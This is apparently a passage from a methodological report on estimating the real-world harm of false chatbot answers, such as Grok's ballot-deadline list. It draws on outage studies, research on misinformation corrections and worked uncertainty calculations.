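Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave researchers a longer interruption to study. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 programmers over four months. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output in Italy by 6.4%. An earlier study of the four days on each side of the ban had found no significant overall effect.

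Many Italians may have got round the block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the brief fall in output to users finding other ways to reach ChatGPT, and tracks the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Bonabi and colleagues argue that these workarounds hardly affected their results. The disagreement matters because if 40% of users kept their access, a comparison of countries would show only 60% of the effect of losing it.

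In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off all access to the AI model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used a weaker model throughout. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that entered a project within a week. Her equation has the same structure as the one for Grok's list, with a term for each programmer and each day. It also has separate terms for the periods before Fable 5's release, before the suspension and after it.

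With Fable 5 available, the share of changes accepted was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so access probably raised it by no more than about four points. But over 90% of changes were accepted anyway, and in a sample Hua examined, programmers had approved 95% of the changes themselves. A better model had little room to raise the share, so this null result reflects how often people accept their own work more than the quality of that work.

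Having access to Fable 5 is also different from using it. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of these programmers' changes before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% afterwards, so access raised use by an average of about 54 points. If the suspension serves as an instrument, dividing the 1.4-point effect of access by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.6 points for a change that used Fable 5, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) also measures the effect of access. Change.org gave petition writers in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before those in Australia, and just over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated.

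All these studies estimate the effect of having a chatbot or a particular model, which combines the effects of its true and false answers. To isolate the effect of one false claim, a researcher needs a date on which the chatbot started or stopped making it, which a model update can provide. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) compares real chats before and after GPT updates and finds that heavy users' conversations lost variety faster after the updates, although only two of its six estimates are statistically significant. If an update removed a false claim, the same method could be used to study actions that depend on that claim, but the update would also have changed thousands of other answers on the same day.

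Companies often correct individual answers without announcing it. We know when Grok stopped giving the nine-state list only because the Minnesota Secretary of State and four colleagues put the date in their letter. If an investigator dates a fix five days too late and compares the ten days before that date with the ten days after it, half of the "before" days already have the correct answer, and the estimated effect is half its true size. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. If only 30% of people who asked got the false answer, comparing everyone who asked with everyone who didn't would give an estimate of only 30% of the false answer's effect.

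Outages are easier to date, and there are more of them. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of major disruption at four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. Because heavy use contributes to these failures, they may coincide with big news, so He's exclusion of news days is sensible.

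Natural experiments would work best with telltale actions, which people would rarely take without the false claim. Soundslice was getting five to ten telltale uploads a day at the height of ChatGPT's error about guitar tablature. At that rate, it would normally expect about 13 in the time covered by 21 two-hour ChatGPT outages. If almost none arrived during the outages, hardly anything except ChatGPT could explain the uploads at other times.

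## What corrections undo and what they reveal

"Correction" can mean that a company changes the chatbot's answer, or that someone tells people who have already seen the false claim that it is false. Changing the answer stops the chatbot from repeating the claim to more people, but it doesn't remove existing screenshots or change what their readers already believe.

When Grok stopped giving the nine-state list on 31 July 2024, copies had been circulating for ten days. The fix could help only people who saw a copy later and asked Grok whether it was true. Some copies last much longer than a social media post. If every chatbot stopped recommending the package "huggingface-cli", the command to install it would still be in the installation instructions of other people's software, and programmers would go on copying it.

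Telling the people who were exposed is harder, because somebody has to find them. Only the chatbot's company can identify the first-hand recipients, from its logs. It could then show them a message the next time they open the chatbot. By contrast, the line that X put above Grok's election answers in August 2024 reached only people who asked a new question about elections, whether or not Grok had ever given them the list. A company may also be reluctant to notify recipients, because it would be admitting the mistake to people who may have lost money by relying on it, as Jake Moffatt did.

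### How much belief a correction removes

Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for the effect a falsehood still has on people after someone has corrected it. Measuring it takes three groups: one that sees nothing, one that sees the falsehood, and one that sees the falsehood and then the correction. In the earlier example, the falsehood raised belief from 8% to 30%. If belief is 14% in the third group, the correction has removed 16 of the 22 points, or 73%. The other 6 points are the continued influence.

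Averaging the false belief that corrections remove with the false belief that remains can make corrections look useless. A 2023 meta-analysis pooled 75 studies of false claims about science and concluded that attempts to debunk them "were, on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this average counted the belief removed as positive and the belief that remained as negative, so a correction that removed half of a falsehood's effect would score zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two and found that corrections lowered false belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 remained.

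Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their meta-analysis in a reply to Butler and colleagues. They write that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and they put the effect at 0.39 standard deviations. They had combined the two measures partly because each set of results seemed to be missing some studies. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the failures, and those who study continued influence may not publish cases where little of it remained. This concern is reasonable, but an investigator who wants to know how many believers are left needs the two figures separately.

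Dividing Simmons's 0.48 by the total of 0.87 does not reliably show that corrections remove 55% of a falsehood's effect, because the two averages come largely from different studies. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, and Simmons advises against citing either average.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that falsehoods had only a slight influence after correction (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). They also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, and worse after a delay or when people had met the falsehood several times. If that holds for chatbots, a quick correction from Grok would have convinced more of its users than a letter from five secretaries of state two weeks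 later.

Laboratory results probably overstate how well corrections work on a real political rumour. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of 0.48 between seeing a correction and believing less in a falsehood that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for falsehoods already in circulation. The average correlation for political claims was 0.15.

### Corrections that remove more than the falsehood added

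*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that tested 22 fact-checks. Seeing a falsehood raised false belief by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by at least 0.59 points. Because the fact-checks removed more than eight times as much false belief as the exposure created, most of what they removed must have been there before the exposure.

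An American study found the same pattern during the 2020 presidential campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 widely shared falsehoods on 17,681 people, on average 13 days after each falsehood first appeared online. For each claim, participants saw nothing, the original post or video, or the original followed by PolitiFact's fact-check. On a 100-point scale, the falsehood alone raised belief by 4.3 points. Adding the fact-check lowered it by 10.5 points, so people who saw both were about six points below those who saw neither.

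The improvement fades. Coppock and colleagues found that 66% of it remained after a week and, for a smaller set of claims, 50% after more than two weeks. They also report that 40% of the effect in Porter and Wood's experiments remained after two weeks. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) found that 39% remained after the same interval, but that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 participants in which the effects had largely disappeared within two weeks, although reminders made them last longer.

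The gap between corrected and uncorrected people in these figures could shrink because corrected people return to the falsehood, or because uncorrected people forget it or learn the truth elsewhere. Coppock and colleagues thought it unethical to leave anyone misinformed, so at the end of the first session they gave the fact-check to everyone who had seen a falsehood. As a result, they could not follow uncorrected believers over time.

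### Better facts and the same vote

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues studied whether correcting a belief changes anything else. Their first experiment, in September 2016, used two online samples of 1,203 and 2,983 Americans. Participants read either an article about birdwatching or one about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he had described rising crime. Some versions of the speech article added official figures showing that crime had fallen for decades. Others included both the figures and a quote dismissing them from Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman at the time of the speech.

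Participants then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 whether they had read about his speech or about birds, so the article had no measurable effect on a belief they already held. The average was 3.31 among supporters who also read the fact-check, and 3.62 among those who read both the fact-check and Manafort's reply. An investigator who used the 0.86-point difference made by the fact-check to measure the speech's influence would have wrongly concluded that the speech had a large effect.

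The fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably supporters or opponents rated Trump. The second experiment, run straight after the first presidential debate, concerned his claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment there became more accurate by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, their intention to vote for him was 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error gives an interval of about −0.07 to 0.05 for this change, so a mass desertion is very unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of a few percent, which would matter in a close election.

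Later studies are consistent with this. Coppock and colleagues found that neither falsehoods nor fact-checks changed people's feelings about the politicians and groups concerned by as much as half a point out of 100. Porter and colleagues detected no change in people's intention to get vaccinated, but their study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.27 standard deviations on that measure, and the true effect may well be smaller.

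An investigator therefore can't assume that behaviour changed in proportion to beliefs. Trump's supporters had many reasons to vote for him, and the crime rate was at most one of them. The tourists who went to Jurilovca had one main reason to go, and would have lost it if they had learned that there was no festival. For each action, the investigator has to estimate what share of believers took it, and should expect a higher share when the action depends on a single fact. Donating to the Democrats after seeing Grok's list is an intermediate case, because a donor who thinks the party has missed nine deadlines may still want to help it in the other 41 states.

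The experiments show that removing a false belief hardly changes political opinions, but they don't rule out that the falsehood had already changed an opinion and that the new opinion survived the correction. Someone might learn that Grok was wrong about Minnesota and still feel that the Democrats had handled the affair badly.

### Warnings, debates and apologies from chatbots

Language models can also deliver corrections. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that people received before they met a falsehood. In the two weeks before the November 2024 election, GPT-4o gave 5,432 registered American voters either a warning about two election rumours or neutral material on a related subject. Nine in ten got this as a chatbot conversation and the rest as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that repeated the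 rumours, which concerned either votes by non-citizens or dead people on the voter rolls.

People who had received the warning agreed with the rumours less than those who had not, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 at first and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. Without a warning, agreement rose by about 0.19 points after people read the articles, so the warnings more than offset that rise.

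The warnings had an even larger effect, 0.48 points, on rumours about the topic they had not covered. The warnings may have made people more sceptical of election rumours in general, or some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Such a warning reduces the initial effect of a falsehood, so an estimate should account for it at the start. It also requires someone to anticipate the falsehood. In the Grok case, the early-July rumours about other states made that just about possible.

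Correcting one falsehood may do little to protect people from the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over a month (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*). Talking to a chatbot about an item raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But when participants then judged new items alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate by the fourth week than in the first session.

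The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the gain. No comparison group did the sessions without a chatbot, so boredom could explain part of the decline. At the start of the last session, before any help, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower, which could be due to chance. The researchers had also removed in advance the news items that the chatbot misjudged, so the 21-point gain applies to an AI that is nearly always right. Still, the participants showed no sign of learning to spot fakes, and an investigator shouldn't assume that people who have been corrected once are harder to mislead the next time.

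*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared ways of correcting a chatbot's own error. In the study, 120 people chatted with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, the claim was corrected by Drew, by a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or by a web page. Belief in the claim fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected it, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did, and 2.6 when the web page did. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 if it had corrected itself and 4.8 if Dr. Kerry or the web page had corrected it.

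Sen and Lee conclude that the three methods corrected the error equally well. But the analysis had about 34 people per group, so the study could have missed a difference of nearly a point between methods. Every group also received a correction, so we don't know how much belief would have faded without one. The finding about trust is more useful here, because it gives companies a commercial reason to tell users about mistakes themselves. However, the user has usually closed the chat by the time anybody notices the error, so the company would have to contact them again.

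### Corrections as a measuring instrument

A company that contacts recipients of a false claim can measure the effect of its correction by choosing at random who hears first. Suppose Air Canada had found 2,000 passengers whom its chatbot had wrongly told that they could claim the bereavement fare after travelling. It writes to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest two weeks later. Just before the second mailing, it surveys both groups and finds that 40% of those not yet contacted believe the false rule, compared with 10% of those who have received the letter. The letter therefore reduced false belief by 30 percentage points, so at least that much remained before the correction.

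Unlike in an ordinary survey, careless respondents who say yes to everything don't distort this comparison, because they are equally common in both groups. But some of the 30 points may have nothing to do with the chatbot, since other airlines do allow such claims. To estimate how many, the airline could send the same letter to a random half of similar passengers who never used the chatbot. If the letter reduced false belief among them by 10 points, the chatbot would account for roughly 20 of the 30.

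The random order also shows how belief affects action. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 passengers still waiting for the letter apply for the refund during those two weeks, compared with 15 of the 1,000 who have had it. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 2.8 to 6.2. The letter serves as an instrument for belief, so we can divide 4.5 by the 30-point difference in belief to estimate that 15% of the people whose belief the letter changed would otherwise have applied. This estimate is too high if the letter also deterred passengers who already knew the rule but planned to apply anyway.

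If people could lose money or miss a deadline while they wait, the company could send the messages in random order over two or three days, which would still allow a rough comparison.

Fixing the chatbot's answer gives a second measurement that doesn't require contacting anyone. If telltale actions fall after the fix, the size of the fall shows how many depended on new answers from the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot had been recommending the Weldborough hot springs, and the hotel got 70 calls about them in the two weeks before the fix and 14 in two weeks some time afterwards. That is a fall of 80%, with an interval of about 64% to 89% if the calls vary only by chance.

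The remaining 14 calls may come from people who saw a copy of the answer, or who asked the chatbot before the fix and travelled later. Such calls also began with the chatbot, so 80% is normally a minimum for its share. The true share may be lower if something else reduces the calls at the same time. For example, companies often fix an answer because a newspaper has reported it, and the newspaper's readers will stop calling too. Fixes that attracted no publicity are therefore more useful to an investigator, although it is also hardest to find out when they were made.

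### Calculating what remains

The effect that remains on a given date is

remaining effect = E × p × (1 − c × k)

E is the initial effect per exposure, and p is its persistence without correction. The correction's reach, c, is the share of remaining believers who receive it, and its effectiveness, k, is the share of those who give up the false belief because of it.

The example below applies the formula to Grok's list as of 5 August 2024, two weeks after the list appeared. It starts with the earlier middle estimate of 120,000 readers in the nine states. All the values are assumed.

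| Step | Assumed value | People |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in the nine states | | 120,000 |
| Believed the claim because of the list | E = 22% | 26,400 |
| Would still believe it on 5 August without a correction | p = 50% | 13,200 |
| Still believe it after corrections | c = 30%, k = 60% | 10,800 |

The corrections reduce the number of believers by about 2,400, far fewer than the 13,200 who forgot the claim or lost interest in it. The main limit on their effect is how many people they reach. If the same correction had reached everyone, 5,300 believers would have remained.

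A correction's reach has to be measured among believers. An official statement may reach 30% of the public but only 10% of the people who believed the list, because those who read such statements tend to be better informed already. With a reach of 10%, about 12,400 people would still believe the list.

An investigator can also mistakenly count corrections twice. If p comes from a survey of the real audience in August, it already includes the effect of the officials' denials, so the investigator should leave out the last step. An experiment that keeps participants away from corrections gives the right p for the formula.

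The effectiveness k can exceed 1. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, the fact-check removed 2.4 times as much belief as the falsehood had added. If a correction like that reached more than about 41% of the audience, the formula would give a negative result, meaning that the audience as a whole was better informed than if the chatbot had never made the mistake. That result can be correct for average belief, but k should be capped at 1 when counting misled people, because correcting one reader's older mistake doesn't help another reader whom the chatbot misled.

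The formula gives the number of believers on one date, and a correction can't reverse what people did before it arrived. A supporter who cancelled a donation on 23 July and learned the truth on 25 July no longer counts as a believer in August, but the campaign may still be without the money. An estimate of actions therefore has to add up what people did on each day they held the belief.

A message from xAI to the users who got the list from Grok would have only slightly reduced the number of believers. If 5% of the 13,200 believers had got the list directly from Grok, a message that reached 90% of them and convinced 60% of those would have corrected about 360 people. A similar message would have helped much more in a case like Air Canada's, where nearly everyone who was misled had asked the chatbot themselves.

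## Combining the parts into one estimate with a range

To estimate how many people acted on a false claim, an investigator multiplies the number of people exposed by the effect per exposure and by the share of those affected who act. Working out how wrong the result could be is harder. The most careful attempt so far concerns Facebook links about vaccines, and its methods can also be applied to chatbots.

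### Headlines, views and intentions

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the study in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted to know how much links on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against Covid-19 between January and March 2021. For each link, they needed the number of views and the effect of one view on a reader's intention to get vaccinated.

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports two online experiments with 18,725 participants in total. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to get vaccinated, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered again. A single false item lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points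 on average. In the second, 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared vaccine articles.

Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only rating that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers allowed for that rating, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

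They could then predict the effect of headlines they hadn't tested. They did this for 13,206 links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times, and weighted each predicted effect by the link's views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. One Chicago Tribune headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached more than 50 million users, while all the flagged links together had 8.7 million views.

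The flagged figure is easy to check. If each of the 8.7 million views lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, about 130,000 people lost that intention. That is 0.056 percentage points across Facebook's 233 million US users.

The unflagged figure depends much more on prediction. Allen and colleagues tested 130 headlines and extrapolated to a hundred times as many. If their method overstates the effect of alarming headlines, it does so for thousands of links at once, so the errors don't average out. The average user also saw vaccine links nearly 12 times. Adding up the effects counts the twelfth view as much as the first, although a reader who no longer intends to get vaccinated after the third headline can't be discouraged further by the rest.

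VaccineNation calls the total a lower bound because the data cover only links, not videos, photos or text posts. But repeated exposure and forgetting could both make the true effect smaller than the estimate, so it is safer to treat 2.28 points as a middle estimate.

### How many vaccinations a lost intention costs

Allen and colleagues also estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated without this content. Since 2.28% of 233 million is 5.3 million, they must have assumed that each lost intention to get vaccinated led to roughly 0.6 fewer vaccinations.

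The 0.6 most likely comes from *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 819 randomised experiments on vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers had surveyed people's attitudes but had no record of who got vaccinated, so they also had to convert survey answers into vaccinations. Across 2,710 US counties, they found a correlation of 0.6 between survey answers and vaccination rates. They divided their cost per person influenced, $3.41, by 0.6 to get $5.68 per extra vaccination. At the same rate, 5.3 million lost intentions would mean 3.2 million lost vaccinations.

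The correlation is weak support for a conversion rate, because it measures how closely two things go together, not how much one changes when the other does. The two numbers are equal only if survey answers and vaccination rates vary by the same amount between counties. Counties whose residents are keener on vaccination may also have more pharmacies or older populations, which would raise vaccination rates regardless of survey answers. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion would fail if the effect of an advertisement faded quickly, or if people who were nearly persuaded faced other obstacles to vaccination. The conversion rate could also be too low, because some counties had only a few dozen survey responses, and such noisy data weaken a correlation.

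In a Swedish trial reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) asked 8,286 adults under 50 whether they would get vaccinated within 30 days, then checked national vaccination records to see whether they had. In the comparison group, 83.2% said they would and 71.6% did.

Some participants received "nudges", such as being asked to write down arguments that might convince someone else. The nudges raised intentions by 1.8 points and vaccinations by 1.2, a ratio of 0.67. This is weak support for 0.6, because the reported p-value implies an interval of about −1.1 to 3.5 points for the effect on vaccinations. The true ratio could be zero or well above one. A payment of about $24 raised intentions by 3.7 points and vaccinations by more, 4.2 points, probably because it also got people to do what they already intended.

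The ratio between effects on intentions and effects on behaviour can be completely unreliable. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021) sent text reminders to patients of a Californian health system, in a trial with 93,354 participants. Some reminders linked to a two-minute video about the vaccines. In separate online experiments, the video slightly raised people's stated interest in vaccination, but it produced no detectable increase in vaccinations among the patients. Fewer than 21% of the patients chose to watch it, whereas the online participants had to. Telling patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccinations by about one percentage point, but the same wording had no detectable effect on intentions online.

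*Predictors of COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (2024), which surveyed American adults three times, found that intentions to get vaccinated were important predictors of who later did. But the estimate here concerns people who waver after reading one headline, and they can differ greatly from people with firm intentions. A range of about 0.2 to 1 is more defensible than a single value of 0.6. That range turns the 3 million into 1 to 5 million, before allowing for any error in the 2.28 points.

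People easily forget the conversion from intentions to vaccinations when they describe the result. In an interview with Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Allen said that people who saw the content were 2.3 percentage points "less likely to get vaccinated", but that figure is for intentions. Three million lost vaccinations among 233 million users is about 1.3 points. Unflagged content accounts for almost all of the 3 million, so false stories did not cause most of them. At the same conversion rate, flagged misinformation accounts for about 70,000 lost vaccinations.

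### A worked estimate for Grok's list

Nobody measured how Grok's false ballot deadlines affected people's plans, so a model of their effect needs more steps. All the values below are assumptions. The outcome is a person's decision not to do something they would otherwise have done for the Democrats, such as donating or volunteering.

| Step | Assumed value | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Had the list on their screens | 2 million | 2,000,000 |
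| Took the claim in | 30% | 600,000 |
| Came to believe it because of the list | 5% | 30,000 |
| Still believed it when they had a chance to act | 40% | 12,000 |
| Had a relevant action open to them | 5% | 600 |
| Acted on the belief | 10% | 60 |

Two million is about the smallest number that fits the secretaries of state's phrase "millions of people". The 5% is much lower than the 22% in the earlier invented examples, which would give an answer of 264 people. The 5% is close to the 4.3 points on a 100-point scale by which false posts raised belief in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, although a shift on a scale is not the same as a share of people convinced.

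The model only multiplies its values together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. A value therefore matters more the further off it could be. Each range in the next table should have about a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the ranges are also assumptions. Each result comes from changing one value and keeping the others fixed.

| Value | Plausible range | People who acted | Share of total uncertainty |
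|---|---|---|---|
| Had the list on their screens | 500,000 to 8 million | 15 to 240 | 21% |
| Took the claim in | 15% to 60% | 30 to 120 | 5% |
| Came to believe it | 1.25% to 20% | 15 to 240 | 21% |
| Still believed it | 20% to 80% | 30 to 120 | 5% |
| Had an action open | 1.25% to 20% | 15 to 240 | 21% |
| Acted | 2% to 50% | 12 to 300 | 28% |

The share of believers who acted matters most and is also the hardest to measure. Public arguments are usually about the first row, the number of people who had the list on their screens. If X published an exact count, nearly four fifths of the uncertainty would remain.

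The estimate also depends on which action the investigator chooses. For something people do within minutes, such as reposting the list, the 40% for persistence doesn't apply. Leaving it out and changing nothing else gives 150 people.

Multiplying averages taken over the whole audience can give the wrong estimate. Suppose half the audience are Democrats and half are Republicans. The list convinces 2% of the Democrats and 8% of the Republicans, an average of 5%. Of the Democrats, 10% had planned a donation to their party that they could cancel, and none of the Republicans had, so this average is also 5%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25% of the people who took the claim in. The correct share is half of 2% of 10%, or 0.1%, because most of the people who believed the list were Republicans, who had no donation to cancel. The estimate falls from 60 people to 24.

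### Why six threefold errors don't make a 729-fold error

Suppose the true value of each of the six quantities very probably lies between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. If all six estimates were three times too low, the product would be 3⁶, or 729, times too low, and the true number of people would be nearly 44,000 instead of 60. But if the errors are independent and each true value has a 2.5% chance of being above its range, the chance that all six are above their ranges is about one in four billion.

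Usually some values are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. To calculate how much remains, we take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The variances of independent errors add, so the uncertainty factor of the product is

F = exp( √( (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₆)² ) )

where f₁ to f₆ are the factors by which the separate values are uncertain. With six threefold errors, F = exp(√6 × ln 3), or about 15. The 95% range for the 60 people is then about 4 to 900.

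The formula is exact if the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and a reasonable approximation for most other shapes. With the unequal ranges in the table, F is about 21, so the range is about 3 to 1,300 people. Knowing the exact audience count would reduce F only to 15, and knowing the exact share who acted would reduce it to 13. Knowing the exact persistence would barely change it.

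### Errors in common, and how to simulate them

The formula fails when one mistake affects several values. An investigator might use the same online panel to estimate the share who read the claim, the share who believed it and the share who still believed it later. If its members are more attentive than ordinary X users, all three values could be too high. In the threefold example, a correlation of 0.6 between the errors in these three values would raise the uncertainty of the product from fifteenfold to thirtyfold. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of the six errors would raise it to about seventyfold. The 729-fold range applies only if all six errors are perfectly correlated.

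Some shared errors cancel out. If a view count includes many people who scrolled straight past the list, the number reached will be too high, but the share of those people who took in the claim will be low. An investigator who measures both in the same audience and multiplies them will get roughly the right number of readers.

A simulation handles these complications without a new formula for each. The investigator gives every value a range and a shape, for example a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, cut off at 100% if the value is a share. The computer then draws one value at random for each step and multiplies them. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the products. The middle one is the median, and removing the lowest 2,500 and the highest 2,500 leaves the 95% range. To include a shared error, the computer draws a single number for the panel's attentiveness in each round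 and uses it to shift all three of the panel's values.

The median and the mean can also be far apart in the simulation. With the ranges assumed for Grok's list, the median is about 60 people but the mean is about 200, because a few rounds produce answers in the thousands. The median is more useful for finding the most likely order of magnitude, but adding up expected harm over many false claims requires the mean, since the rare large cases contribute most of the total.

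A published range doesn't always reflect this kind of uncertainty. Dai and colleagues estimated that sending their reminders to every American adult would get an extra 3.31 to 5.68 million people vaccinated. The lower figure is based on the 2.1-percentage-point effect on vaccinations anywhere, and the higher one on the 3.6-percentage-point effect on vaccinations at the patients' own health system. Neither figure accounts for sampling error or for differences between elderly patients in Los Angeles and the rest of the country. The higher figure also includes patients who would otherwise have been vaccinated somewhere else.

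### Credit for several causes

Grok's list and Mike Johnson's remark on ABC may have reached many of the same people. Suppose that together they convinced 1,000 people that the Democrats were too late, and that 700 of them would still have believed it without Grok and 500 without Johnson. Grok's effect is 300 people and Johnson's is 500. These add up to only 800, because either source alone would have convinced the other 200. At Jurilovca, the two effects added up to more than the size of the crowd, because some visitors needed both sources to persuade them to come.

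For most purposes the right figure for Grok is 300, the number of people who would not have held the false belief if Grok had given no list. If a court has to divide damages, it needs shares that add up to the whole. One method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what each source adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Grok adds 500 if it comes first and 300 if it comes second, so its share is 400 and Johnson's is 600. Because this method is a rule for dividing fairly, a report shouldn't give 400 as the number of people Grok misled.

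Adding up separate campaigns can also count the same person more than once. Athey and colleagues multiplied their average effect by the 2.1 billion different people the advertisements reached and got 11.6 million people influenced. When they counted each campaign's audience separately, the total was 26.8 million, because many users saw several campaigns. They describe the larger figure as a count of influenced opinions. If a chatbot gave one user four false answers about voting, adding up the effects of each answer would likewise count influenced opinions rather than people.

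### When a value is unknown

When an investigator has no evidence for one step, it may be better to work out the lowest and highest possible answers than to invent a plausible value, which makes the estimate look more informed than it is. If nothing is known about the share of believers who acted, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Given the other values in the model for Grok, the investigator can then conclude only that at most 600 people acted. That may be enough to decide whether the incident could have swung a national election.

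Often the overlap between two groups is also unknown. In the model, 40% of the 30,000 believers still held the belief when they could act, and 5% had something relevant to do. Multiplying these shares gives 600 people, but this assumes that the potential donors forgot the claim at the same rate as everyone else. If a and b are the two shares, the share of people in both groups is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two. Here it is between 0% and 5%, so between 0 and 1,500 people both kept the belief and could act on it.

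Unlike 95% ranges, limits like these must contain the true answer if the other values are right, but they give no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. An investigator should report them separately and not use them in a simulation as if every value between them were equally probable.

### Checking the product against behaviour

A model built from separate parts should predict something countable. Around 500 of the model's 30,000 initial believers would have lived in Minnesota. If one in 200 of them called the state's election office, it would have received two or three extra calls. A comparison between states could detect an increase of 16 calls at best, so finding no increase would fit the model but hardly test it. Finding 50 extra calls would mean that the model's estimate of the number of believers, or of the share who called, was about 20 times too low.

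The calls wouldn't show which of the two was wrong. An investigator can still use them by adding the call rate to the simulation as another uncertain value and giving less weight to the rounds whose predictions fit the office's records badly. This narrows the range for the combination of values that determines the calls, even if each value remains uncertain.

Telltale actions allow a better test when the chatbot's company publishes its own numbers. If OpenAI disclosed how many users had received the false instruction about Soundslice, anyone could use the same kind of model to predict how many followed it, then compare the prediction with the estimate of 60 to 240 people.

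*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, an experiment that counted actual vaccinations, provides a comparison for the vaccine study. It estimates the effect of an online advertising campaign in US counties, where one extra vaccination took about 116 views of an advertisement. For flagged misinformation, the estimate is about 70,000 lost vaccinations from 8.7 million views, or about one for every 125 views. The advertisements and the false stories pushed people in opposite directions and may not have been equally persuasive, but the similar rates make the estimate for flagged misinformation look plausible in size.

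Other field results point to smaller effects. In the experiments that Athey and colleagues pooled, people saw the advertisements in their ordinary feeds and answered a survey question 4 to 48 hours later. The share of favourable answers rose by 0.55 points on average, but by only 0.1 points (interval about −0.7 to 0.9) for the question about willingness to get vaccinated. One of the researchers worked for Meta, which sells these advertisements, so a bias towards small effects seems unlikely. Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, reached nearly 15 million people in six countries and found no message that beat a placebo advertisement in all six. An alarming story may well be more persuasive than a public health advertisement, but these results are still a reason to put much of the range for Allen and colleagues' estimate below 3 million.

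### Canada's 2,800 deaths

Estimating deaths and costs takes more steps. The Council of Canadian Academies' expert panel commissioned a simulation of the pandemic in Canada from March to November 2021 for its report *Fault Lines* (2023). The simulation followed imaginary people aged 12 and over week by week, giving each an age, a province and a willingness to get vaccinated. The modellers first matched it to the real numbers of vaccinations, cases and deaths. They then ran it again with more people willing to get vaccinated and compared the results.

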